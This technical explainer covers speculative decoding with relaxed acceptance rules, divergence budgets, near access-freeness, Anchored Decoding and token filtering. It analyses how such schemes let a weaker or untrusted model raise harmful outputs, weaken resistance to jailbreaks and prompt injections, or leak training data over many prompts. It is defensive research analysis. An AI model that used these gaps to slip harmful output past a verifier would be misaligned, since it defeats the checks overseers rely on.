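The exact rule rejects many harmless drafted tokens. In the A, B, C example it rejects 30% of drafted tokens, and no exact rule that judges tokens one at a time can reject fewer. With three drafted tokens per round, raising the acceptance rate from 70% to 90% would increase the average output of a verifier pass from 2.5 tokens to 3.4, according to the formula from Leviathan and colleagues. Developers who want the extra speed relax the rule and tolerate an output distribution that differs from p. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* lists vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and SGLang among the serving programs that support relaxed rules.

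### The price of fewer rejections

Yin and colleagues work out the least bias that a relaxed rule can have. Their Theorem 5 covers rules that accept every token at least as often as the exact rule does, that is, with probability at least min(1, p/q). For any such rule,

P(reject) + smallest achievable bias = TV(p, q).

The bias is the total variation distance between the output distribution and p. The smallest achievable bias is the minimum of this distance over all replacement distributions.

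Under the exact rule, acceptances alone give every over-proposed token its full probability, p(x). A looser rule that accepts more of these tokens raises their probability above p(x), and replacement draws can't lower it. The bias is therefore at least as large as the fall in rejections.

In the example, the exact rule accepts half of the drafted A's. To cut the rejection rate from 0.3 to 0.1, a system has to accept five out of six, so it emits A with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3. Replacing all the remaining rejections with C minimizes the bias and gives output probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The bias is then 0.2, equal to the reduction in the rejection rate.

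A poor replacement distribution increases the bias. If the system draws its replacements from p, the output probabilities are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14, and the bias rises to 0.26. At least two published rules, FSD and FLy, draw from p. Yin and colleagues compared the two replacement distributions on 200 prompts, with a 70-million-parameter draft model and a 2.8-billion-parameter verifier. Two automatic judges showed a small but consistent preference for text from the better distribution, choosing it 52.5% to 57.5% of the time.

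The theorem concerns a single token, and the bias accumulates over a response.

### What each rule limits

Lenience accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, p(x) / (ℓ · q(x))),

where ℓ is between 0 and 1, and draws replacements from the usual residual distribution. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* derives the output. An over-proposed token appears with probability q(x) or p(x)/ℓ, whichever is smaller, and an under-proposed token ends up somewhere between q(x) and p(x). No token is therefore more than 1/ℓ times as likely as under the verifier. In the terms used earlier, the max-divergence is at most log(1/ℓ) bits per token.

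Linear mixing applies the exact rule to a composite of the two models, (1 − λ)p + λq, like the one in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. The bias is λ · TV(p, q), and the rejection rate is (1 − λ) · TV(p, q). Zorel, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Speculative Diffusion Is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* that mixing achieves the highest possible acceptance rate for a given limit on the bias. The proof needs only the triangle inequality. A target within ε of p can't be closer to q than TV(p, q) − ε, and mixing gets exactly that close. The result holds only for the next token and for a target that the system fixes before it sees the draft.

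Lenience achieves the same acceptance rate at the same bias, so this optimality is no reason to prefer mixing to lenience. The two differ on rare tokens. Suppose the draft model also proposes a harmful token D 1% of the time, while the verifier would produce it one time in a million. The table takes that 1% from A's draft probability. It also includes a threshold rule, which accepts any token at least half as probable as the verifier's most likely token and redrafts otherwise.

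| | Draft q | Verifier p | Lenience, ℓ = 0.6 | Mixing, λ = 2/3 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0000017 | 0.0067 | 0 |
| Drafts rejected | | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Bias | | | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Lenience and mixing reject equally often and have the same bias, but lenience emits D once in 600,000 draws and mixing emits it once in 150. For safety, the cap on the ratio matters much more than the position on Yin and colleagues' line. Adding a constant ε to the acceptance ratio p/q has the same weakness as mixing, because the rule then accepts a drafted D with probability at least ε, however low the verifier's probability for it.

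The Cactus rule chooses its target after seeing the drafted token, raising that token's probability as far as a limit on KL divergence (or a similar measure) allows. Zorel and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover this. The limit applies separately to each token the draft model might propose, so if the draft model proposes many tokens too often, the total bias can exceed what any one adjustment would cause.

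A threshold rule does not by itself limit how far the output distribution can be from the verifier's. Tokens that pass keep their relative proportions from the draft model, as with the yes-or-no vetoes described earlier. The rule in the table removes D completely, yet the output is as far from the verifier's distribution as the raw draft is. The result can be worse when the choice is between refusing and complying. Suppose the verifier would open with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the rule accepts any token with at least a tenth of the top probability. "Sure" passes because 0.10 is more than 0.09, so if the draft model always proposes "Sure", the system always complies.

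### Learned rules

Some systems learn when to relax the acceptance rule. *DIVERSED* (Wang, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) uses linear mixing with a weight that changes from token to token. A small neural network sets the weight based on the internal states of both models. Wang and colleagues train this network by reinforcement learning, with one reward for a good final answer and another for a high acceptance rate.

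With an 8-billion-parameter Llama verifier and a 1-billion-parameter draft model, DIVERSED raised the acceptance rate on school mathematics problems from 45% to 73%, while accuracy stayed at 67%. On programming problems, acceptance rose from 26% to 85% with no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe this as better than the Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs that fixed mixing can reach. Their result doesn't contradict Theorem 5, because they measure task quality against time. At each token, DIVERSED is still a mixture of p and q, with the full total variation bias that the theorem requires.

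The network learns which deviations are harmless for the task it trains on. After training on news summaries, it scored 62% on the mathematics problems, five points below the verifier. The reward has no term for safety, and nothing prevents the network from giving the draft model most of the weight on a harmful prompt.

Other systems train a judge that decides whether to keep a token the exact rule would reject. According to *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, an over-proposed token that the judge approves appears with its full draft probability. If the judge failed to reject D in the example, D would appear 1% of the time. Accuracy depends heavily on the judge's training data. With one judge trained on nine parts mathematics to one part code, accuracy was 83% on a harder mathematics test and 77% on a programming test. Reversing the proportions lowered these scores to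 64% and 58%.

### When a draft is sure to pass

For systems that use greedy decoding, Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, derives certificates of acceptance. A certificate is a threshold on KL(p‖q), and any draft model below the threshold is sure to have its token accepted. If p₁ and p₂ are the verifier's two highest probabilities, the certificate for strict greedy decoding, in nats, is

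p₁ · ln(2p₁/(p₁ + p₂)) + p₂ · ln(2p₂/(p₁ + p₂)).

The certificate is the KL divergence of the closest draft distribution that could lead to a rejection, in which the top two tokens are tied. If the verifier gives "Sorry" 90% and "Sure" 10%, the certificate is 0.37 nats. At 51% and 49%, it is 0.0002 nats. The certificate cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

Sharma extends the method to several relaxed rules. One accepts any token whose probability is within a margin t of the top token's, and another accepts any token with at least a fraction α of that probability. A third, from the Medusa system, lowers its threshold when the verifier is uncertain. Top-m rules require the token to be among the verifier's m most likely, and usually to fall within one of the margins as well.

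Sharma computed the certificates for Qwen3-4B as it answered 500 chat prompts. Under strict greedy decoding, the median was 0.62 nats and the 5th percentile was 0.007. A margin of t = 0.3 hardly changed the median but raised the 5th percentile to 0.107, and Medusa's rule raised it to 0.378. Relaxation therefore helps most at steps where the verifier's top tokens are nearly tied. A jailbreak that brings a model close to complying would create such a step, and the relaxed rule would let the draft model choose the token.

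Under a relaxed rule, the certificates guarantee acceptance but don't guarantee that the output is close to the verifier's. In the A, B, C example, the verifier alone would always choose C, and the draft model always proposes A. With a margin of 0.15, A passes every time, so the system never outputs C. Drafting several candidates is safer. If the system drafts the two most likely tokens and keeps the verifier's choice when it is one of them, the median certificate rises to 1.04 nats and the output stays the same.

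### Lower accuracy and longer answers

In tests, relaxed rules often appear to cause almost no loss of quality. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* finds that some of these results depend on the wrong comparison. A threshold rule discards improbable tokens, which can itself raise accuracy, so it should be compared with an exact acceptance rule applied to a verifier that discards the same tokens. In that comparison, one threshold rule lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on easy school mathematics and 6.7 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

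The losses were larger with EAGLE-3, a system that drafts a tree of candidates. With Medusa's rule, the system scored 69.8% on a mathematics test and accepted 4.6 tokens per step, while the matched baseline scored 76.1% and accepted 3.9. In ordinary speculative decoding, the distortion from a threshold rule disappears as the draft model approaches the verifier, but the paper proves that some of it remains under EAGLE-3.

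The same study tested which part of lenience protects quality. It started from linear mixing on programming problems, with a 72-billion-parameter verifier and a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model. With only the cap on over-proposed tokens added, the system solved 75% to 76% of the problems at every setting, about as many as with exact verification. With only the treatment of under-proposed tokens changed, it solved 50% to 66%. The cap removed most of the extra speed, with 5.5 to 5.6 tokens accepted per step instead of 6.0 to 9.2. These tests all had answers a program could check, and none measured safety.

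Relaxed rules can also make answers longer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, tested five training-free rules on six datasets with twelve pairs of models, 360 combinations in all. At each rule's loosest setting, the system produced on average 1.34 times as many tokens per verifier pass as under exact verification, but its answers were 1.54 times as long. The median length ratio was only 1.08, so a minority of combinations account for most of the increase. In 114 of the 360 combinations, the relaxed rule needed more verifier passes than exact verification. Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations that had a graded answer.

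Wang and colleagues examined the extra tokens that the relaxed rules accepted. Under four of the five rules, the verifier gave the median extra token a probability between 1% and 9%, compared with 78% to 93% for tokens that both rules accepted. The fifth rule admitted few extra tokens, mostly ones the verifier ranked first or second, and lost only half a point of accuracy on average. In models that reason before answering, most of the additional text was reasoning. It often continued after the model had found the answer, or used up the token limit before the model could give one. When they forced 1,132 such runs to stop reasoning near the limit, correct answers rose from 126 to 439. They don't know why an improbable token tends to lengthen the reasoning.

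DIVERSED's speed measurements can't reveal this problem, because they time the generation of a fixed number of tokens.

Average response length also gives a simple check on bias. An exact decoder's responses have the same average length as the verifier's, apart from random variation. If responses can be at most 2,000 tokens long and the average rises by 500, the decoder's distribution over whole responses must differ from the verifier's by at least 500/2,000 = 0.25 in total variation. An unchanged average does not rule out bias, because the distribution can change while the average length stays the same.

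### Rare harms and average scores

An average quality score can stay almost constant while rare harmful outputs become much more common. Suppose a relaxed rule raises the chance of a catastrophic answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. Even if every such answer scores 0 instead of 1, the average falls by only 0.1 percentage points. A test with 200 questions has a random error of two or three points, and 82% of the time it would contain no catastrophic answer. Higher scores on ordinary answers can also hide the change. DIVERSED's news summaries scored higher than the verifier's, 12.1 against 9.9 on a measure of word overlap, although its output had moved away from the verifier's. Most quality tests contain only harmless requests, so they would not reveal even a large change in how the system responds to an attack.

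*Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (October 2026) tests six relaxed rules on 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions with text hidden in its input. It also tests them on two standard benchmarks of programming and mathematics. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model at temperature zero, converted from the paper's relative scores. The last column averages the results for all six rules, with settings from cautious to very permissive.

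| | Draft model alone | Verifier alone | Exact rule | Relaxed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted | 20% | 90% | 91% | 74% |
| Prompt injections resisted | 3% | 82% | 75% | 58% |
| Programming problems solved | 40% | 85% | 83% | 80% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 50% | 93% | 93% | 90% |

Relaxing the rule lowered scores by about 17 percentage points on each kind of attack and about 3 on the other tasks. Part of the difference arises because the draft model is much worse at resisting attacks. But even as a share of the gap between the two models, the loss was 22% to 24% on attacks and 7% on the other tasks. The exact rule should have matched the verifier but scored seven points lower on prompt injections, which shows how noisy these figures are, though the losses on attacks are clearly larger than that. Those losses also began at lower acceptance rates, often around 30%,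 whereas for several rules the scores on ordinary tasks stayed steady until about 70%.

The paper explains the difference with a bound on how far a relaxed rule can change the average of any score between 0 and 1:

|average under s − average under p| ≤ Σₜ TVₜ · Iₜ.

TVₜ is the largest bias at position t, and Iₜ is the largest difference that the choice of token there can make to the expected final score. If a response that opens with "Sorry" nearly always refuses and one that opens with "Sure" nearly always complies, I₁ is close to 1. In a mathematics problem, an error at any step can make the answer wrong, so Iₜ is spread more evenly across positions. The paper estimated TVₜ and Iₜ by sampling and found that, on attacks, both were concentrated in the first few tokens.

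Its corrected verifier, SecureSD, therefore applies the exact rule to the first L tokens of a response and the relaxed rule to the rest. For the Qwen pair, L = 1 recovered the whole average loss on jailbreaks. A Llama pair of similar size needed L = 4, and L = 1 recovered very little. Speed hardly changed in either case. On prompt injections, L = 1 recovered about half of the Qwen pair's loss, and the pair needed L = 8 to return to the level of the exact rule.

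The correction gives the first L tokens exactly the verifier's joint distribution, but after that the relaxed rule still admits just as much bias at each step. If a response opens harmlessly and becomes dangerous halfway through, the draft model has the same influence over the dangerous part as it would without SecureSD.

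## How per-token limits add up over a response and over many prompts

A relaxed acceptance rule may change each token's probability only slightly, but a response contains hundreds of tokens and a user can send thousands of prompts. How quickly these changes add up depends on how one measures them.

### Three composition rules

If the decoder's next-token distribution stays within some limit of the verifier's at every step, whatever the preceding text, then each of the three distances gives a limit for the whole response.

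For total variation, imagine the decoder and the verifier writing side by side. As long as their texts agree, one can draw the two next tokens jointly so that they differ with probability δₜ, the total variation distance at that step. The chance that the texts differ by the end is then at most the sum of these probabilities, so

TV(s, p) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T.

If a decoder emits a banned token with probability 0.001 at each step and the verifier never does, the bound over 400 tokens is 0.4. The decoder emits at least one banned token in 1 − 0.999^400 = 33% of responses, which is fairly close to the bound.

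The other two rules start from the log ratio of the whole response. Its probability is a product, so the log ratio is a sum:

log( s(x)/p(x) ) = Σₜ log( s(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ).

Averaging both sides over the decoder's own responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence. The KL divergence of the whole response equals the sum of the expected KL divergences at each step. If each term is instead at most kₜ bits, the sum is at most k₁ + … + k_T, so the max-divergence of the response is at most the sum of the per-step maxima. It can be smaller, because there may be no text that reaches the maximum at every step.

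If a rule allows 0.05 bits of max-divergence per token, no token can be more than 3.5% more likely than under the verifier. Over 400 tokens this adds up to 20 bits, a factor of about a million, so a harm with a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the verifier can reach about 10⁻³. Some harms can grow this much. For example, if the harm is one particular 400-token text and the verifier gives each of its tokens a probability of 95%, the text has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Raising each token's probability to 98.3% brings the text's probability to about 10⁻³.

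At 600 tokens the bound reaches 1 and rules nothing out. Lenience with ℓ = 0.6 allows 0.74 bits per token, so its bound reaches 1 at 41 tokens. To keep a 400-token response within one bit in total, a rule could allow only 0.0025 bits per token, which is a 0.17% increase in a token's probability.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues introduced a guarantee of this kind for copyright, called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work, they compare a model with a "safe" model trained without access to it. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every work, its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most k bits.

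Let s be the model, p the safe model and H the set of outputs that copy the work. The two event bounds from the start then apply. If k limits the max-divergence, then s(H) ≤ 2^k · p(H). If k limits only the KL divergence, then s(H) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) · p(H) + δ, provided the log ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average except with probability δ.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. The combined model gives each text the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Rescaling divides by the overlap, which is the sum of those smaller probabilities, so the max-divergence is at most the logarithm of 1/overlap. Suppose each model recites a memorised text from its own half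 of the data 50% of the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. The overlap is then 0.5. The combined model never recites either text, and no output is more than twice as likely as under either original model, so the limit is one bit.

Vyas and colleagues applied this rule one token at a time to two language models with 350 million parameters each. The limit averaged 0.23 bits per token, or 7% of the 3.2 bits of entropy in a typical token. They argue that such a limit can be useful even though it adds up over many tokens. If these averages hold throughout, a safe model would write a given 100-token passage with a probability of about 2^−322. Over those 100 tokens, the combined model's limit would let that probability rise by a factor of 2^23, to about 2^−300.

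This works for copying because each additional token makes an accidental copy less likely. Most other harms don't become rarer with length. A model that complies with a dangerous request one time in a million won't necessarily comply less often when its answers are longer, because many different texts count as complying. An allowance of 23 bits multiplies that one-in-a-million probability by about eight million, so the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out.

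### Why a KL limit is weaker

In the earlier example, one bit of KL divergence allowed a one-in-a-million harm to occur in about 7% of responses. Much rarer events are hardly safer, since an event with a probability of 2^−100 under p can still occur in about 1% of responses. If a decoder gives that event a probability of 1.1% and otherwise imitates p, the log ratio is about 93 bits on responses where the event occurs and almost zero on the rest, which averages one bit. A limit of one bit on max-divergence would instead keep the event's probability to at most 2^−99.

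The concentration condition closes this gap by limiting how often such large ratios occur. To prove the bound, Vyas and colleagues split H into texts whose log ratio is at most (1+ε)k and texts whose log ratio is higher. The first group contributes at most 2^((1+ε)k) · p(H) to the probability of H, and the second contributes at most δ. In the example, δ is 1.1% for any threshold below 93 bits, so the bound correctly allows the event to happen 1.1% of the time.

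Long responses don't automatically satisfy the condition. The sum of many independent log ratios tends to stay close to its average, but the tokens of a memorised passage are far from independent. Once a model starts reciting, almost every token that follows is much more likely than under the safe model, so the summed log ratio keeps growing.

If the earlier 20-bit budget limits max-divergence, a one-in-a-billion harm can reach one in a thousand responses. If it limits only KL divergence, the same harm could occur in about 70% of responses.

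### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) turns the KL version of near access-freeness into a practical way of generating text. The trusted model, p, is the small one, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The large model, q, is more capable but may have memorised copyrighted books. At every step, the system computes both distributions and samples from a blend of them, rather than drafting and rejecting tokens.

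The blend s is the distribution closest to q that stays within the step's budget kₜ:

minimise KL(s‖q), subject to KL(s‖p) ≤ kₜ.

To solve this, put a price λ on divergence from p and minimise KL(s‖q) + λ · KL(s‖p). Written as one sum, this is

Σ s(x) · [ (1+λ) log s(x) − log q(x) − λ log p(x) ].

As with the reward-tilted distribution, the minimum is at the distribution that the other terms define once they are normalised. Here it is a weighted geometric mean:

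s(x) = p(x)^(λ/(1+λ)) · q(x)^(1/(1+λ)) / Z.

At λ = 0 the blend is q, and as λ grows it approaches p. A numerical search finds the λ at which the blend's divergence from p equals the step's limit. If q's divergence from p is already below the limit, the system samples from q unchanged. In the A, B, C example, λ = 1 weights the two models equally and gives probabilities of 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22. This blend diverges from p by 0.13 bits, compared with 0.4 bits for q.

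A fixed budget would be wasteful because the two models agree about most tokens. He and colleagues therefore let the system bank what it doesn't spend. If k is the nominal allowance per token, the budget at step t is

kₜ = max(0, t·k − amount already spent − prefix debt).

The prefix debt is a deduction from the allowance for suspicious prompts. The system compares the two models' probabilities for each token of the prompt and averages the log ratios of the five tokens that q favours most strongly over p. The opening of a famous novel produces a large debt, because q has probably memorised it. Until the allowance exceeds the debt, the system samples from the trusted model alone. With a debt of 5, this covers the first 50 tokens if k = 0.1, but only the first three if k = 1.5. He et al. found that copying usually starts early in a continuation, so they deduct the debt at the beginning.

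The sequence-level theorem follows from the chain rule. After t tokens, the per-token KL divergences add up to at most t·k minus the debt, or zero if the debt is larger. For responses of at most T tokens, the KL divergence from the trusted model is therefore at most K minus the debt, where K = k·T.

At each step, the system counts an average over possible tokens against its budget, so the amount counted can be much smaller than the log ratio of the token it emits. In the earlier example, the risky model proposes a harmful token D 1% of the time, and the trusted model proposes it one time in a million. Sampling from q uses 0.51 bits, so a system with a one-bit budget can sample from q and emit D 1% of the time, although D's own log ratio is 13.3 bits.

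He and colleagues also derive a max-divergence version, which caps each token's probability at 2^(kₜ) times its trusted probability and scales up the probabilities of the other tokens to compensate. With the same one-bit budget, it emits D twice in a million and barely changes the probabilities of the other tokens. In their tests, this version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

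### Tests on six pairs of models

The tests paired each of two trusted models, TinyComma (1.8 billion parameters) and Comma (7 billion), with each of three risky ones, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 divide text into the same tokens, so the other five pairs used a version that works one byte at a time, with a limit of 800 bytes instead of 200 tokens.

He and colleagues asked the systems to continue passages from 16 copyrighted novels and measured overlap with the originals in six ways. The longest run copied by Llama 3.1 on its own averaged 10.7 words, compared with 1.7 for TinyComma. They tried values of k from 0.1 to 20 and looked for settings that removed at least 75% of the gap between the two models, averaged over the six measures.

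At that level of protection, the blend remained about as useful as the risky model. With TinyComma and Llama 3.1, 53% of the claims in generated biographies were correct, and a language-model judge rated fluency 4.0 out of 5. Llama 3.1 alone scored 52% and 4.0, while TinyComma alone scored 9% and 3.0. The best competing method, which takes the probabilities of common words from the small model, scored 44% and 3.8. Across all six pairs, Anchored Decoding scored 48% to 56% for accuracy and 4.0 to 4.5 for fluency. For the token-level pair, it generated text about 1.1 times slower than the risky model.

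Staying close to a weak model sacrifices some accuracy. In the biographies, accuracy recovered more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones as k increased. A large disagreement between the models may mean that the risky model has memorised a text or that it knows an uncommon fact.

### What the budgets allow

He and colleagues use k = 1.5 as a representative setting with strong protection. They work in natural logarithms, so the limit over 200 tokens is 300 nats, or 433 bits. Even if this limited max-divergence, it would not constrain the probability of any event more likely than 10^−130 under the trusted model. With KL divergence, the guarantee is weaker still. If a 200-token passage averages 3.2 bits per token under the trusted model, that model would write it with a probability of about 2^−645, but the theorem alone would allow the system to recite it 67% of the time.

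The algorithm is stricter than its theorem's bound because it has to spread the total allowance over many steps. Suppose the trusted model gives each token of a memorised passage a probability of 11%, and the risky model gives each nearly 100%. With k = 1.5 and no unused allowance carried over from earlier tokens, the blend can raise each token's probability to about 86%. It then reproduces 20 tokens in a row about 5% of the time, and 200 almost never. This probably explains much of the reduction in copying.

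That protection does not extend to a harm that depends on one token. Suppose "Sure" leads to a dangerous answer, the trusted model would write it one time in a million, and the risky model is almost certain to write it. At the first token, an allowance of 1.5 nats lets the blend write "Sure" 14% of the time. Banking unused allowance makes this worse. If the choice comes at the tenth token and the first nine use none of their allowance, the system has 15 nats available, and writing "Sure" every time uses only 13.8.

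Switching to max-divergence would not solve this at the same limit, since 15 nats would still allow the probability of a harm to rise by a factor of 3.3 million. To keep a one-in-a-million harm below one in 100,000, the max-divergence over the whole response must be at most 2.3 nats. Over 200 tokens, this is 0.0115 nats per token, about a ninth of the smallest k in the tests.

These budgets make more sense for copyright, where He and colleagues consider a worst-case limit too restrictive because infringement depends on substantial similarity. They also suggest using the method for policy compliance and code safety, but the good results on copied novels are weak evidence for those uses, because a single decision can determine whether the response is harmful.

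### A fresh budget for every prompt

Near access-freeness limits the response to each prompt separately. Over N prompts, the consequences depend on whether the harm fits inside one response.

If each response to N prompts stays within a budget of k bits relative to the safe model, the chance of at least one harmful response is at most N · 2^k · p(H), where p(H) is the safe model's highest probability of harm on any of the prompts. A budget of k = 1 at most doubles the safe model's risk, so with p(H) = 10⁻⁹, a million prompts give at most a 0.2% chance of a harmful response.

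A user may assemble something harmful from many responses. Whether harm occurs then depends on the whole exchange, which we can treat as a single long response. If each of N responses has a limit of k bits, the limits add up to N·k bits, so 30 responses at one bit each could raise the probability of harm by a factor of up to about a billion.

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a per-response limit of k bits of divergence can fail to protect training data over many prompts, however small k is. The proof constructs a model whose entire training set a user can recover. The bits of the training data are numbered, and when the prompt is the number j, the model answers 0 or 1, giving the true value of bit j with probability 2^k/2. A fair coin gives that value with probability 1/2, so the model's max-divergence from the coin is exactly k bits. For k = 0.1, the model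 is right 53.6% of the time. A user who asks about 1,050 times and takes the majority answer gets the correct bit with 99% confidence, and can repeat this for every other bit.

Cohen's other construction needs only one prompt and applies to the method of Vyas and colleagues that combines two models by taking the smaller probability. Suppose the training procedure adds a lookup table to each model that maps a description of each training work's ideas to the work's full text. When a user enters such a description, the model trained on that work always returns the text. The other model has no matching entry, so it generates text as usual and gives the copyrighted text some tiny probability. The smaller of the two probabilities is zero for every other text, so rescaling raises the copyrighted text's probability to 1. The combined model then outputs the work verbatim to a user who needs to know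 only its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their limit for this method depends on the prompt. The two models hardly overlap on this prompt, so the limit may be hundreds of bits, which is too high to offer any protection. The problem comes from rescaling a tiny overlap, which is like redrafting until something passes. A system that returned nothing in such cases, as consensus sampling can, would avoid it.

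Some experimental evidence also comes from image generators. Cohen discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that sends the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the image closest to a target work. The success rate rose from 0.4% for one image to 13.6% over repeated attempts with the work's original caption, and from 8.5% to 77.4% with prompts optimised for the attack. The defended system kept a fixed share of its samples instead of applying a fixed limit on the log ratio, so the original theorem does not directly cover it.

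Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings, and objects mainly to treating the definition as sufficient. He et al. likewise say that their guarantee doesn't certify that an output is free of infringement. Even if nobody would build models like the two constructions on purpose, the constructions are harder to dismiss when a model is untrusted. A developer who uses a verifier because the other model might be misaligned can't assume that model has no hidden behaviour.

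A system could address repeated prompts by keeping one budget for a whole conversation. That budget would then cover anything the user assembled from the conversation. Once it ran out, though, the system would have to sample from the trusted model alone, and a user could get a new budget by opening a new conversation.

Cohen instead proposes training the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training item can change the resulting model. The guarantee applies to the model itself, so it doesn't weaken as the user sends more prompts. If no copyrighted work's expression appears in more than one training item, the chance of copying anything is at most about e^ε · N · β, where ε is the privacy parameter, N is the number of copyrighted works the training data draws on, and β is the chance that the user would copy a given work using a model that wasn't trained on it. With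 ε = 5, N = 200,000 and β = 10⁻⁹, the bound is 3%.

Cohen considers it hopeless to prepare data this carefully for training a large model from scratch, though it may be possible for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items. The approach also works only if the harm can be traced to a single training item. That is often possible for a copied poem, but a model's ability to explain how to make a weapon may come from thousands of ordinary documents.

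## Why filtering each token gives the wrong mix of permitted texts

A divergence budget limits how much more likely a harmful text can become, but sometimes a developer wants to rule out certain texts completely, such as any response that contains a customer's password. Developers usually do this by filtering tokens. At each step, a checker removes every token that would make an acceptable ending impossible, and the system samples from the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

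Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, separate two goals that such a system might have. One is to produce any permitted text that the model could have written. The other, which is harder, is to produce permitted texts in the model's own proportions. This means conditioning the model on the text being permitted:

p(x | permitted) = p(x)/P for a permitted text x, and 0 for any other.

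Here p is the distribution of the language model whose tokens the checker filters, and P is the total probability of permitted texts under p.

Filtering each token is very good at producing some permitted text, but it usually gets the proportions of permitted texts wrong. In one example from Botta and colleagues, a model writes random bits and the only permitted text is a string of zeros. For 20 bits, writing whole strings and discarding the failures takes about 21 million model calls on average, while filtering bit by bit takes 40. This section assumes for now that the checker is always right about whether an unfinished text can still end acceptably, because the proportions are usually wrong even then. Real checkers make mistakes, and some systems backtrack to recover from them.

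### Examples of the distortion

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three-bit texts. The model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, and a text is permitted if it contains exactly one 1. The checker allows either bit at the first step. If the model writes 1, the checker forces two zeros, so 100 appears half the time. If the model writes 0, the second bit is also free, so 010 and 001 each appear a quarter of the time. Without the checker, the model is equally likely to write any of the three, so conditioning on the text being permitted would give each a probability of 1/3.

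Botta and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that forbidding even a single string can distort the mix of permitted texts. In their example, the model writes D random bits, and only the string of all ones is forbidden. The checker has nothing to block until the model has written D − 1 ones, and then it forces a zero. The string 11…10 therefore has probability 1/2^(D−1), twice the 1/2^D of every other permitted string. With three bits, 110 appears a quarter of the time and the other six permitted strings an eighth each, whereas conditioning on the string being permitted would give each of the seven a probability of 1/7.

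In real code the distortion can be much larger. Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, asked a model for the command that computes a matrix's rank in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The model's most likely answer, matrix_rank (57%), no longer exists in that version. The second most likely, linalg.matrix_rank (19%), is correct. The filter allows "matrix_" because an unrelated command, matrix_power, begins the same way. It then blocks "rank", which has 99.6% of the probability at that point, and "power" has most of the rest. As a result, the model writes matrix_power 58% of the time with the filter, compared with 0.2% without it.

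### Dividing by the probability kept

Let mₜ be the total probability of the tokens that the checker allows at step t. The filter divides each allowed token's probability by mₜ so that they sum to 1. Over a complete text, this gives

s(x) = p(x) / (m₁ · m₂ · m₃ · …).

Conditioning divides every permitted text's probability by the same number, P, but filtering divides it by the product of the probability masses left at each token after the checker blocks some options. A text's probability therefore rises most when the checker blocked a lot of probability on the way to it. The three-bit example shows the calculation.

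| Text | Model p | Mass kept at each step | Product | Filtered | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives the same reweighting and calls the resulting divergence from the model a "projection tax". Each step adds log(1/mₜ) bits. In the example, the total is two bits for 100 and one bit for each of the other permitted texts, for an average of 1.5. The conditioned distribution diverges from the model by only log(8/3) = 1.42 bits, the least possible for any distribution restricted to the permitted texts.

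The formula also limits how much harm a filter can add, by a short direct calculation. No mₜ exceeds 1, so filtering never makes a permitted text less likely than it was under p. It only hands out the 1 − P of probability that belonged to forbidden texts. For any set H of permitted texts, then,

s(H) ≤ p(H) + (1 − P) under filtering, and s(H) = p(H)/P under conditioning.

Filtering each token and conditioning on the whole response being permitted can give very different results, even when the model rarely writes anything forbidden. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain the words "You can make it from". In 9,999 out of 10,000 of those, the next words name a chemical on a forbidden list. In the remaining one, they name an equally dangerous chemical that the list omits, so the unfiltered model names that chemical in one in a million responses. Conditioning hardly changes this rate. Filtering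 blocks every listed chemical and raises the rate of the unlisted one to 1%, which is exactly the limit in the formula.

Speculative sampling does not correct the distortion. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a system filters both the draft model's and the verifier's probabilities and then applies the usual acceptance rule, the output distribution exactly matches that of the filtered verifier. In 33 combinations of model and constraint, the samples were within 0.007 of this prediction in total variation.

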